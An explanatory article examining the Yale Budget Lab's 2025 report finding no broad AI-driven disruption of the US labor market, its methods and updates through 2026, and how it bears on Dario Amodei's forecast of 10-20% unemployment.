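# The Yale Budget Lab's 2025 finding that AI had not disrupted the US labor market

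## The warning and the report

On 1 October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, published a report on how generative AI had affected American jobs since November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Its four authors found no discernible disruption of the labor market as a whole. Four months earlier Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had warned that AI could soon push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Commentators have since used the finding against the warning, although the report covered 33 months of past data and Amodei was forecasting up to five years ahead.

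### What Amodei told Axios

Amodei gave his forecast in an interview that the US news site Axios published on 28 May 2025. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* paraphrases him as saying that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10-20% within one to five years. The closest direct quotation describes a scenario in which AI cures cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs", which Axios called "one very possible scenario" in his mind.

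The word "bloodbath" is Axios's. It appears in the headline and twice in the article's text, but never in a quotation from Amodei. Others soon attributed it to him anyway. When the Budget Lab's authors wrote about their findings for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, they said "CEOs" were predicting bloodbaths. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) still referred to Amodei's repeated warnings of a white-collar bloodbath, in an article that also noted how far his framing had shifted over the past year.

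Some coverage also dropped the lower ends of the ranges. On the day of the interview, Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, gave the unemployment range correctly in the body of the story, but the summary at the top gave only "as high as 20%". The article also changed "one to five years" to "within five years".

As Axios reported it, Amodei's forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030 and uses the word "could" without giving a probability. The half about entry-level white-collar jobs is hard to check because Amodei did not define them. The half about unemployment is easier. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate was 4.0% in November 2026, so it would have to rise to two and a half times that level to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range. But the rate covers only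 people who have a job or are looking for one, so a graduate who gives up looking does not raise it. It fell by a tenth of a point that month because the labor force shrank, by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year.

Axios expected employers to first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and only after that replace workers with agents, meaning AI systems that carry out work on their own. It cited research by Anthropic showing that people at the time used AI mainly to help them do their jobs. Amodei thought companies would move toward having AI do the job instead, in "as little as a couple of years or less". He said he was speaking up in the hope of pushing the government and other AI companies to prepare, and he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. He also said critics would accuse him of hyping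 his own product.

### The Budget Lab's two questions

Natasha Sarin, Danny Yagan and Martha Gimbel founded the Budget Lab at Yale Law School in April 2024. All three had worked on economic policy in the Biden administration, and Gimbel had been a senior adviser at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The lab mostly estimates the effects of tax cuts, tariffs and other federal proposals, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing the math on federal policy*. It describes itself as non-partisan, according to the introduction to *How to Wrangle the President's Economists*, Statecraft's interview with Gimbel.

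The report's full title is "Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market: Current State of Affairs". Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) lists its authors as Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee. Gimbel, the lab's executive director, was the lead author. Kinder is a senior fellow at Brookings, and Kendall and Lee worked at the Budget Lab.

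The Yale Budget Lab researchers asked whether the labor market was changing faster than it had during earlier technological shifts, and whether there was any sign that AI had affected employment across the economy. They concluded that "the broader labor market has not experienced a discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release" (quoted in Alleyne, 2025, *Yale Study*). They added that this was unsurprising, since new technologies have usually taken decades to disrupt workplaces on a large scale. The words "broader" and "discernible" limit the finding to the labor market as a whole and to disruption that the researchers' methods could detect.

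### What the terms mean

National statistics do not record whether AI cost someone a job, so economists have to look for indirect evidence. The Budget Lab used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey of US households from which the government calculates the unemployment rate and the share of people in each occupation. According to a 2026 Brookings review of the research, the CPS has a much smaller sample than the records of the payroll company ADP, which limits what economists can learn from it about narrow age groups.

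The authors used the CPS to calculate the *occupational mix*, the share of employed people who work in each occupation. Suppose that 3 in every 100 employed people answer customers' calls, and that a few years later 2 do, while one more works as a nurse. The mix can change this way while total employment stays the same. But if every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, the mix would not change, and the losses would show up only in the count of people out of work. It makes sense to check both measures, as the authors did.

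To connect either number with AI, economists need to know which jobs AI might affect. They usually measure this by *exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially, whether or not anyone uses it for them. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the best-known scores. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 reviewed 19,265 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. About 19% of workers had at least half of their tasks exposed, assuming that companies build further software on top of the models. With the language models alone, the figure based on the human ratings was 3%.

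A high score therefore describes what is technically possible. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that they measured potential impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", and they did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) warn that policy researchers still rely on scores calibrated to a model from early 2023. They cite a replication in which three newer models applied the same rubric and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. If the choice of rater can change the results that much, a ranking of "exposed" occupations is less precise than it looks.

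*Observed usage* is what people are recorded doing with an AI system. The main source is Anthropic's data on Claude. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Budget Lab authors' own Brookings article about the report, describes little correlation between usage and exposure. Coding dominated the Claude conversations and writing was overrepresented, partly because Claude has a reputation for being good at both. Several clerical occupations, by contrast, rank high on exposure and low on usage, according to the Brookings review. That gap could mean that AI is less useful to clerks than the exposure scores imply, or that its effect on them has yet to arrive, and usage data cannot show which is true.

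Anthropic also sorts usage into *automation*, where AI does a task in the worker's place, and *augmentation*, where it helps the worker do it. Anthropic's first study of this kind, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), classed 57% of Claude conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation, with the caveat that people may rework an answer after they leave the chat. The authors' Brookings article puts automation at 77% among businesses that build Claude into their own software. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) counts by task and finds automation predominant in 97% of tasks for business software, compared with 47% in the chatbot. Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation rose slightly in both settings between November 2025 and February 2026.

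None of these percentages is a share of jobs. Someone who has Claude draft an email from start to finish has automated a task but still has a job. *Displacement* is the loss of jobs, or of hiring that would have happened, because AI does the work. Lost hiring is easy to overlook because nobody gets fired. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory report on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. That fits the sequence Axios laid out, but the evidence comes from Anthropic's own customers. There is also good reason to be cautious about employers' accounts because, as the Brookings review points out, a chief executive would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

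### Why radiologists still have jobs

Radiology shows that an occupation can be highly exposed to AI without losing jobs. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. By early 2026 radiology accounted for about three-quarters of some 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, according to Knowable Magazine, and AI matched or exceeded doctors at reading images. Yet the number of active radiologists in the US grew by about 10% over the decade, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis.

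One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Another is that cheaper and faster imaging can increase demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scans take up half of a radiologist's time and AI halves that time. A hospital that needed 100 radiologists would then need 75 for the same patients, but if it got a third more patients, it would need 100 again. Actual case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. A third reason is that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read.

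Gimbel used radiologists to make this argument when the report came out. "Exposure to AI doesn't mean your job disappears," she told Roytburg (2025), in *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real*. The example proves little beyond that, because few occupations have a law that requires human involvement, an aging population that needs more of the service every year, and a long list of other duties. A translator may have none of these. Herpfer also considered the job safe only until AI can do all of its tasks.

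### Three claims that people run together

People debating the report mix up three claims: that AI has already disrupted the whole labor market, that it has already hurt some groups of workers, and that it will cause mass unemployment within a few years. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

The Budget Lab tested for disruption across the whole labor market and did not find it. Particular groups could still have been harmed. If an occupation that employs one worker in a thousand vanished, the national mix of occupations would change by only a tenth of a percentage point. "Our paper does not say there's been no impact," Kinder told Roytburg, and she named translators and customer service representatives among those who might have lost work. Gimbel sometimes made a stronger claim. In the Financial Times' *AI is not killing jobs, finds new US study*, she said of the idea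 that AI is taking people's jobs that "we really cannot find any sign that this is happening". Kinder's version fits the evidence better, and the newspaper's headline went further than either of them could support.

Researchers still dispute whether AI has hurt particular groups, especially early-career workers aged 22 to 25. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment had fallen for this age group in occupations exposed to AI. The Budget Lab says its results are consistent with an effect of AI on these workers, but also with a weak labor market that happens to be hurting the same people. The Brookings review calls claims of harm to particular groups premature because exposed occupations differ from the rest in other ways, such as how heavily employers over-hired during the pandemic.

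The researchers did not try to forecast mass unemployment, and they cautioned that their analysis was not predictive, as Nolan (2025) reported in *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us*. Gimbel and Kinder told Roytburg, however, that they expected the first clear, systemic effects to take years rather than months. Amodei's window runs until May 2030, so their timing may not be far from his, but unlike him they did not put a number on the size of the effect. Kinder said only that generative AI "could end up being phenomenally transformative".

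## How the Budget Lab looked for disruption, and what it found

If AI were taking over office work on a large scale, fewer people would hold the jobs it can do, and more of the unemployed would come from those jobs. The Budget Lab looked for both patterns. It also compared the recent pace of change in the labor market with the years when computers and the internet arrived, and separately examined recent graduates and three industries highly exposed to AI. It found no clear sign that AI was having an effect in any of these analyses.

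### The dissimilarity index

Their main tool was the *dissimilarity index*, which reduces the change in the occupational mix between two dates to one number. To calculate it, take the change in each occupation's share of employment, ignore whether it is a rise or a fall, add up all the changes and halve the total:

D = ½ × Σ |later share of occupation *i* − earlier share of occupation *i*|

Suppose an economy has three occupations, which employ 50%, 30% and 20% of workers, and some years later the shares are 46%, 31% and 23%. The changes are 4, 1 and 3 points, which add up to 8. The index is half that sum, or 4, because the 4 points the first occupation lost are the same 4 points the other two gained. An index of 4 means that 4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix.

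The index counts only net changes. If a nurse becomes a teacher and a teacher becomes a nurse, the index does not change. *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* (Urwin, 2025) treated it as the share of workers who had switched jobs, which is a different and usually much larger number. A rise in the index is not necessarily bad news. The researchers said they were testing for AI moving workers between jobs, automating them out of a job "or creating new jobs", in a passage quoted in *AI is not yet replacing workers in the US, researchers find* (Nicolaci da Costa).

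The index is useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which jobs AI threatens, so it would show a large upheaval even if the exposure scores were badly wrong. *AI*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, points out that the data and code are public, so others can check the calculation. Its author found the report convincing, though he had not rerun the code. He also noticed that "unemployed" does not seem to be one of the occupations, so job losses move the index only if they change each occupation's share of the people still working.

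### Computers, the internet and ChatGPT

The occupational mix is always changing, so the Budget Lab needed to know how much change is normal. It measured the change from three starting points: 1984 for computers, 1996 for the internet and November 2022 for ChatGPT. The change since ChatGPT's release was "only about 1 percentage point higher" than during the adoption of the internet, according to the report, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Are AI Tools Eliminating Jobs?* That means about one more worker in every hundred would have had to change occupation to restore the starting mix.

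Press accounts misreported this result. CFO Brew's *AI's changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025) attributed the gap to generative AI, but the gap is only the difference between two periods, whatever caused it. Urwin gave figures of under 5% for the ChatGPT period, about 6% for computers and just over 7% for the internet. Those figures would make the ChatGPT period the calmest of the three, which contradicts the report.

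The authors also argued against blaming AI because the faster change was "not a large difference and predates the widespread introduction of AI". Nolan reported that most of the shifts were already under way in 2021. Gimbel told Roytburg that other causes were a slowing economy, an aging population and falling immigration. The 2026 Brookings review likewise found that the job mix had not changed faster since ChatGPT came out. It had changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but less than in the 1910s or in the 1940s and 1950s, when workers were leaving agriculture for factories and offices.

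This is good evidence that ChatGPT did not set off a sudden upheaval, but weaker evidence that AI contributed nothing. Much of the change in 2021 presumably came from the pandemic and the recovery, and that effect should have faded. If it did, and AI replaced it as a cause of change, the index could have kept rising at the same pace. The researchers allowed for this in their Brookings article, writing only that AI "may not be the primary driver".

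### Three industries

The Budget Lab then calculated the index within information, financial activities, and professional and business services. All three had changed more than the economy as a whole. Information, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, had changed the most, and Urwin puts the change at 14% after 33 months. But the trends in these industries also began before ChatGPT, and the researchers judged that the large shifts in information "seem to be a feature of the industry itself", as quoted by CFO Brew.

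They are probably right, but the effects of AI are hard to identify in an industry that is always in flux, because there is always another explanation for the changes. Sampling error makes this worse. The index counts increases and decreases alike, so errors do not cancel out. Suppose an occupation makes up a steady 10% of an industry, but the survey finds 9% the first time and 11% the second. The index then rises even though the occupation's share has not changed. These errors tend to be larger for groups in which the survey reaches fewer people.

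### Recent graduates

The problem of small samples is most serious for young graduates. The Budget Lab compared the occupations of graduates aged 20 to 24 with those of graduates aged 25 to 34 over time. If AI were closing off junior jobs, the younger graduates would have to take other work, and their mix of occupations would become less like that of the older group.

The difference between the occupational mix of recent graduates and that of the older group grew a little. Urwin reports that it mostly stayed between 30% and 33%, which he again interprets as the share of graduates changing jobs. It more likely means that about three in ten recent graduates would have to change occupation to match the older group's mix. He puts the latest divergence at three points, while Futurism's *New Yale Study Finds AI Has Had Essentially Zero Impact on Jobs* puts it at about six. The gap may have widened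 by the time Futurism looked, or the two writers may have read an uneven line on the chart differently.

The authors did not dismiss the result. They thought AI or a weak job market might explain it, and according to Nolan, they also allowed that employers and job seekers may have been reacting to talk of AI replacing workers. They asked readers to treat the figures with caution because the samples were small. Pooling more months of the survey would make the samples larger. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, does this in *Class of 2026*, where each year's figures for young graduates combine twelve months of data. However, pooling makes a sudden change take longer to show.

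The comparison also leaves out graduates who have found no work at all, since they have no occupation to compare. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, filled part of that gap with unemployment data from the same survey for June, July and August 2026. They found no statistically significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate for recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase that summer. With samples of this size, a modest increase could easily fall short of significance.

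### Workers in exposed jobs

The Budget Lab next sorted occupations into groups with low, middle and high exposure to AI, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the high-exposure group should fall. According to Datamation, the shares in all three groups had been stable since early 2023.

This is the most direct test of the fear that AI is wiping out white-collar work, and the result is hard to reconcile with large losses concentrated in exposed jobs. But the groups are broad, so the high group's share could stay the same if customer service shrank while another highly exposed occupation grew. A steady share also doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because the share might have risen without it.

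### The unemployed

The Budget Lab also looked at the jobs that unemployed people had held before. If AI were putting people out of work, the newly unemployed should increasingly come from exposed occupations. The average share of exposed tasks in their old jobs was about 25% to 35% however long they had been out of work, and the report found "no clear upward trend", as quoted in Search Engine Journal.

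An average like this moves slowly. Suppose 100 unemployed people come from jobs in which, on average, 30% of tasks are exposed. AI then puts five more people out of work, from jobs in which 80% of tasks are exposed. The average rises only to 32.4%, well inside the reported range, even though AI has increased the number of unemployed people by 5%. The measure also leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation to score.

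Comparing unemployment rates between groups of occupations avoids the problem with the average. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, makes this comparison. Its authors, who include Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, ranked workers by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points in the least exposed. They concluded that the labor market was softening in general.

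The brief strengthens the Budget Lab's case because it uses different exposure scores, which three other researchers published in 2021, though it draws on the same household survey. The difference of 0.08 points is too small to suggest that exposure protects anyone. Office workers also usually start from a lower unemployment rate than manual workers, so a similar rise in points can be a larger proportional increase for them. Even so, unemployment did not rise clearly more among the most exposed fifth than among less exposed workers, as it should have if AI had been pushing large numbers of people out of exposed jobs and into unemployment.

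### What people use Claude for

The last measure used observed AI usage instead of exposure. The Budget Lab took Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for and estimated the share of American workers in occupations where that usage is mostly automation. According to Datamation, the share was either about 70% or a few percent, depending on how one treats tasks missing from the data.

A hypothetical example shows why the range can be so wide. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, but only three appear in Claude conversations, and people mostly automate two of them. If the researchers leave out the 17 missing tasks, the occupation is 67% automated. If they count each missing task as zero, it is 10% automated. If the cutoff is 50%, the first method puts all of the occupation's workers in the automation group and the second puts none of them there. Neither method is obviously right, because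 a missing task may be one that nobody uses AI for, or one that people do with ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot instead.

So we can learn almost nothing from the level of these shares about how much work AI has automated. The authors relied on the trend, and the shares of workers in the automation and augmentation groups barely changed between 2022 and 2025, as Urwin reports. They concluded that usage showed no sign of being connected to changes in employment or unemployment. But Anthropic did not publish data of this kind until 2025, so a series that goes back to 2022 can only show whether people have left the occupations where Claude users now automate tasks, not how automation itself has grown.

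The researchers acknowledged that one company's data can settle little, and they asked all the leading AI companies for usage figures covering both individuals and businesses. In their Brookings article, they named Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and credited OpenAI with sharing summary statistics. Kinder and Gimbel told Roytburg that they expect displacement to come from firms that redesign whole workflows around AI, so figures on business use would matter most. Even with complete figures, researchers would need to match them with employers' hiring records to tell whether AI had eliminated jobs.

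### How big a fire would show

The authors wrote for Brookings that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would clearly detect a burning house. Readers can check this claim using the index's formula.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in exposed occupations. If a group that makes up 1% of employment shrank by that much, the index would move by at most about 0.16 points. The whole gap between the ChatGPT and internet periods was about six times as large, and the Budget Lab considered that gap small, so nobody would notice a 0.16-point change on its chart.

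Now suppose that half the jobs disappear in a group of occupations making up 10% of employment. Of every 100 workers, five lose their jobs and find no others, which leaves 95. The group's share falls from 10% to 5 in 95, or 5.3%, and the index moves by about 4.7 points if the other occupations keep their relative sizes. If this happened within a few years, the change would be unmistakable. Unemployment would also rise by about five points if those people kept looking for work. The authors' claim about the burning house therefore holds, at least for job losses that happen quickly. Spread over ten years, the same losses would add less than half a point a year to the index, which would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary change.

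These two cases are far apart. The United States has more than 150 million jobs, so one point on the index stands for more than 1.5 million of them. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) gives a real example. In 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs, employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025 while total employment rose by 0.8%. If the group had kept pace with total employment, it would have had about 100,000 more jobs. That net shift is less than a tenth of a point on the index, although shifts among the 18 occupations would add to it. Customer service representatives had some of the heaviest losses.

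Some kinds of harm would not change the index, however large. If employers replaced younger staff with older people in the same occupation, every occupation would keep its share of employment and the index would stay at zero. This matters because the payroll study found that employment fell among young workers and stayed stable among experienced ones.

AI could even lower the index. Suppose an occupation would have grown from 2% to 2.5% of employment, but AI lets employers manage without the extra people, so it stays at 2%. The index would be half a point lower than it would have been without AI, and the labor market would look calmer. This possibility matters because Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

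### The updates through October 2026

The Budget Lab had promised to keep monitoring the data, and its conclusion did not change over the next year. In early 2026 it reported a picture that "largely reflects stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. People from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer than before. Gimbel told Rogelberg that a real disruption would bring massive changes in the mix of jobs and in how long people from exposed jobs stayed unemployed. She expected the next big test to come with a recession, which would give companies a stronger reason to adopt AI.

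Fortune (2026) quotes the same words about stability from the lab's April report. In June, *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the occupational mix was changing slightly faster than it had in the early years of computers and the internet, but along a similar path. Unemployed people's exposure to AI followed much the same trend whether they had been looking for work for less than five weeks or more than six months.

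The latest update is from 14 October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release. The lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), and changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI. The updates are not independent confirmations, since the lab kept the same general approach and its measures could again miss any harm they missed in 2025. But they do answer the objection that the original report, at 33 months, came too soon for a large disruption to show, since the lab still had not found one a year later, when much more capable AI was in use.

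## Does the finding rebut Amodei's forecast?

The Budget Lab's finding is good evidence that AI was not taking jobs on a large scale in the summer of 2025. It has little bearing on whether AI will do so by 2030, which is what Amodei warned about. The report mostly kept the two claims apart, but many people who cited it did not.

### How people used the report

The authors were the first to cite the data against talk of a jobs bloodbath, in a Brookings article, but they put "for now" in the title and wrote that the picture could change at any point. In one passage they went further, suggesting that AI was behaving more like a "normal technology", as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect, than like the rapid takeoff forecast by the AI 2027 project. Data from 2022 to 2025 can't do much to support that suggestion, because a scenario that predicts upheaval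 in 2027 is also consistent with a quiet 2025.

Press coverage in October 2025 was less careful. Tom's Guide's *AI was supposed to take our jobs* said that despite the warnings, "the data tells a different story". Nolan wrote that the conclusion "flies in the face of" the doomsayers' more dramatic claims, but she also thought it reasonable to expect broad effects to take more than three years to appear. If so, their absence after 33 months doesn't contradict anyone who predicted them for later.

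Gimbel told Rogelberg that companies blame AI for layoffs to avoid telling investors that they have struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and policy uncertainty. She thought this explained why so many people believed the losses had already begun. Rogelberg also cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that employers attributed 55,000 US job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. So AI was a minor cause of layoffs even if employers reported their reasons accurately, although these figures leave out jobs that companies never filled.

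This argument weakens one kind of evidence for displacement in 2025, but Gimbel did not extend it to later years. She said that a technology being able to do something doesn't mean everyone loses their job tomorrow, but added, "It doesn't mean they won't lose their jobs in five years, though."

The most sweeping version came in May 2026 from a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, which has invested billions in AI. David George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, dismissed predictions of permanent, economy-wide unemployment as "unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history". He did not name Amodei. He cited the Budget Lab's April update beside three studies of firms, which a16z's newsletter edition of the essay quotes:

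- A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, based on four surveys, found that more than 90% of firms on average saw no effect of AI on employment over the past three years.
- A Census Bureau working paper found that only about 5% of the firms using AI reported any effect on headcount. Increases (2.3% of firms) were about as common as decreases (2.0%).
- A National Bureau of Economic Research paper on corporate executives found no meaningful change in total employment so far, but some shift of work away from routine clerical tasks.

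These studies strengthen the case that little had happened yet, because they asked managers while the Budget Lab relied on a survey of households. But they too mostly describe the past. George mentions what firms expect only in a footnote, where he concedes that their employment expectations are still largely for no change "but skew more to the downside", which is weak support for calling the whole idea a fantasy.

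### What the dates allow

The Budget Lab's original data ended around August 2025, three months after Amodei's interview and nine months before the earliest date in his range. One would expect a calm labor market at that point whether he was right or wrong, so the finding is weak evidence either way.

The finding does count against parts of the Axios article that carried the forecast. Axios wrote that the shift to automation had begun, and pointed to layoffs of 6,000 people at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike. Those layoffs total 8,000 in a country with more than 150 million jobs, and Axios quoted only CrowdStrike as mentioning AI. Axios also reported a consensus that the move to AI agents would come "gradually and then suddenly, perhaps next year". That meant 2026, and there has been no sudden change in the national figures.

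People who think the report undermines Amodei's forecast have a better argument than the finding alone. Earlier technologies took decades to change work because companies had to invest in other things, reorganize and deal with regulation. Nolan notes that computers weren't common in offices until nearly ten years after their debut. And if AI is going to put a tenth of the labor force out of work by 2030, some sign of it should appear before then.

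Early signs of displacement can be very small. Suppose AI had put 0.1% of workers out of a job by August 2025, and that share then doubled every six months. A year later it would be 0.4%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the unemployment rate. But it would reach 3.2% in February 2028 and 12.8% in February 2029, well inside Amodei's window. Nobody has shown that displacement is growing like this, but the example shows that his forecast is compatible with little visible disruption in 2025 and 2026. It would be much harder to reconcile with little visible disruption in 2028.

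### Will AI spread faster than computers did?

The argument from history assumes that AI will spread at about the usual speed. An April 2026 map of the debate by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts Amodei among the "alarmed" and Kapoor and Narayanan among the "patient". It traces the disagreement to two questions, neither of which can be answered with the Budget Lab's data: how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and spread through the economy, and how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear.

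In their Brookings article, the researchers gave two reasons AI might spread faster. Nobody has to buy expensive hardware or lay cables to use a chatbot, and new features reach users at once. But they thought privacy, liability and poor data were still holding companies back, especially in law, finance and medicine.

AI systems have also become much more capable since the report came out. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Lichtenberg (2026) was still citing the 2.5% figure in spring 2026, when setting out the case for slow adoption in *The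 AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*.

The Budget Lab's 2025 data reflect how employers responded to systems that failed nearly all such projects, so they are a poor guide to how employers will respond to systems that complete two in five.

Still, the same jump poses a problem for Amodei's forecast. The score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, and over roughly the same period the Budget Lab kept finding no connection between AI and employment. Companies may need more time to reorganize. Another possibility is that an agent that falls short on three projects in five still needs a person to check its work and redo much of it. In that case, the effect on jobs may stay small until failures become rare.

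### What Amodei has said since

Amodei came closest to replying in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that some critics had missed his range of one to five years and thought he was claiming that AI was already displacing jobs, "which I agree it is likely not". So he and the Budget Lab agreed about the present. Neither that essay's discussion of jobs nor the policy essay he published in June names the lab.

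Amodei repeated the forecast about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but left out the 10-20% unemployment rate. His wording was also less precise than before. He wrote in one place that AI "could displace" those jobs, and in another described them as "disrupted", which could mean much less than displaced. He didn't say whether the five years still ran from May 2025.

The essay is more useful for its account of how displacement would happen, which Amodei illustrates with farming. At first, machines took over parts of the work and made farmers more productive. He argues that even when machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so wages and perhaps even the number of workers can keep rising. Employment collapses only once machines do all or nearly all of the work. When that happened in farming, workers moved to factories and the economy recovered.

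This gives Amodei an answer to the demand for early signs. If employment holds up until AI can do nearly the whole job, he should expect stable data for most of the forecast window. The drawback is that very little could count against the forecast until late in that window.

Amodei said he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the rest of the farming story. He expects it to improve too fast for people to adjust, and to cover so many kinds of thinking that someone who loses a job in finance can't simply move to consulting or law. He also worries that it will first overtake people of lower ability, who can't solve the problem by retraining. Developers also look for the gaps in AI's abilities that would have left work for people, and train the next model to fill them.

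That matters for George's main argument, that people who fear mass unemployment commit the "lump-of-labor" fallacy by assuming there is a fixed amount of work to do. Amodei had explicitly rejected that assumption four months earlier. He claims that AI will be good at the new jobs too. George's examples don't test this claim, because none of the machines in them could do the work that displaced people moved on to. His travel agent example also shows how slow past adjustments were. Travel agents' payrolls have roughly halved since 2000, so they had a quarter of a century to find other work.

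In May 2026 Amodei appeared with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation, first made about coal, that people may use more of something in total when it becomes more efficient to use. If AI does 90% of a job, Amodei said, the other 10% expands to fill people's time. He also warned again that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption". The January essay had already mentioned Jevons and used the same 90% example, though Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented this as a new narrative. Amodei had changed the emphasis, perhaps to suit an audience from the financial industry, but his argument was much the same.

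In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei saw a "decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, though he denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom". This warning was more severe than the original in one respect, since lasting job loss is worse than a few years of high unemployment. But he gave neither a figure nor a date. The policy framework that Anthropic released with the essay has figures, but only as scenarios to prepare for, with unemployment at roughly 5%, at 10%, and at unprecedented levels. The company wrote that it was difficult to predict how, or how quickly, any of this might happen. The May 2025 warning is therefore still the one that people can check.

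### Anthropic's own economist

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on X that drew on 18 months of the company's research. He saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market so far, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more in the jobs that people most use Claude to automate. A paper Anthropic published in March had likewise found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. But McCrory did see softer hiring of young workers in exposed jobs.

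This agrees with the Budget Lab's own comparison of Claude usage with unemployment. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring customers and regulators, but the unemployment figures come from the government.

McCrory's forecast conflicts with that of Amodei, his chief executive, less than Lichtenberg implied by calling the essay a rebuttal. McCrory wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027, but Amodei's forecast extends almost three years beyond that. McCrory's forecast, if correct, rules out only the early part of Amodei's range. McCrory also acknowledged that the outlook could change if AI began to automate innovation itself.

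McCrory and Amodei do disagree about how long AI's weaknesses will last. McCrory attributes the calm to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities, which are strong at some tasks and poor at others. He noted that the Labor Department's database contains no occupation for which Claude handles every task. In Amodei's account of farming, people keep their jobs at this stage, so both men can explain the data up to July 2026. But Amodei thinks developers fix most weaknesses within months. If he is right, the protection McCrory describes could be temporary.

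### Unemployment so far

By November 2026, a year and a half after the interview, unemployment had fallen to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). The number of unemployed people had fallen from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. That drop is less encouraging than it looks, because the labor force shrank by about as much, leaving employment roughly unchanged. Still, unemployment was far below what Amodei described. With a labor force of this size, a rate of 10% would mean about 17 million unemployed people, some 10 million more than in November 2026.

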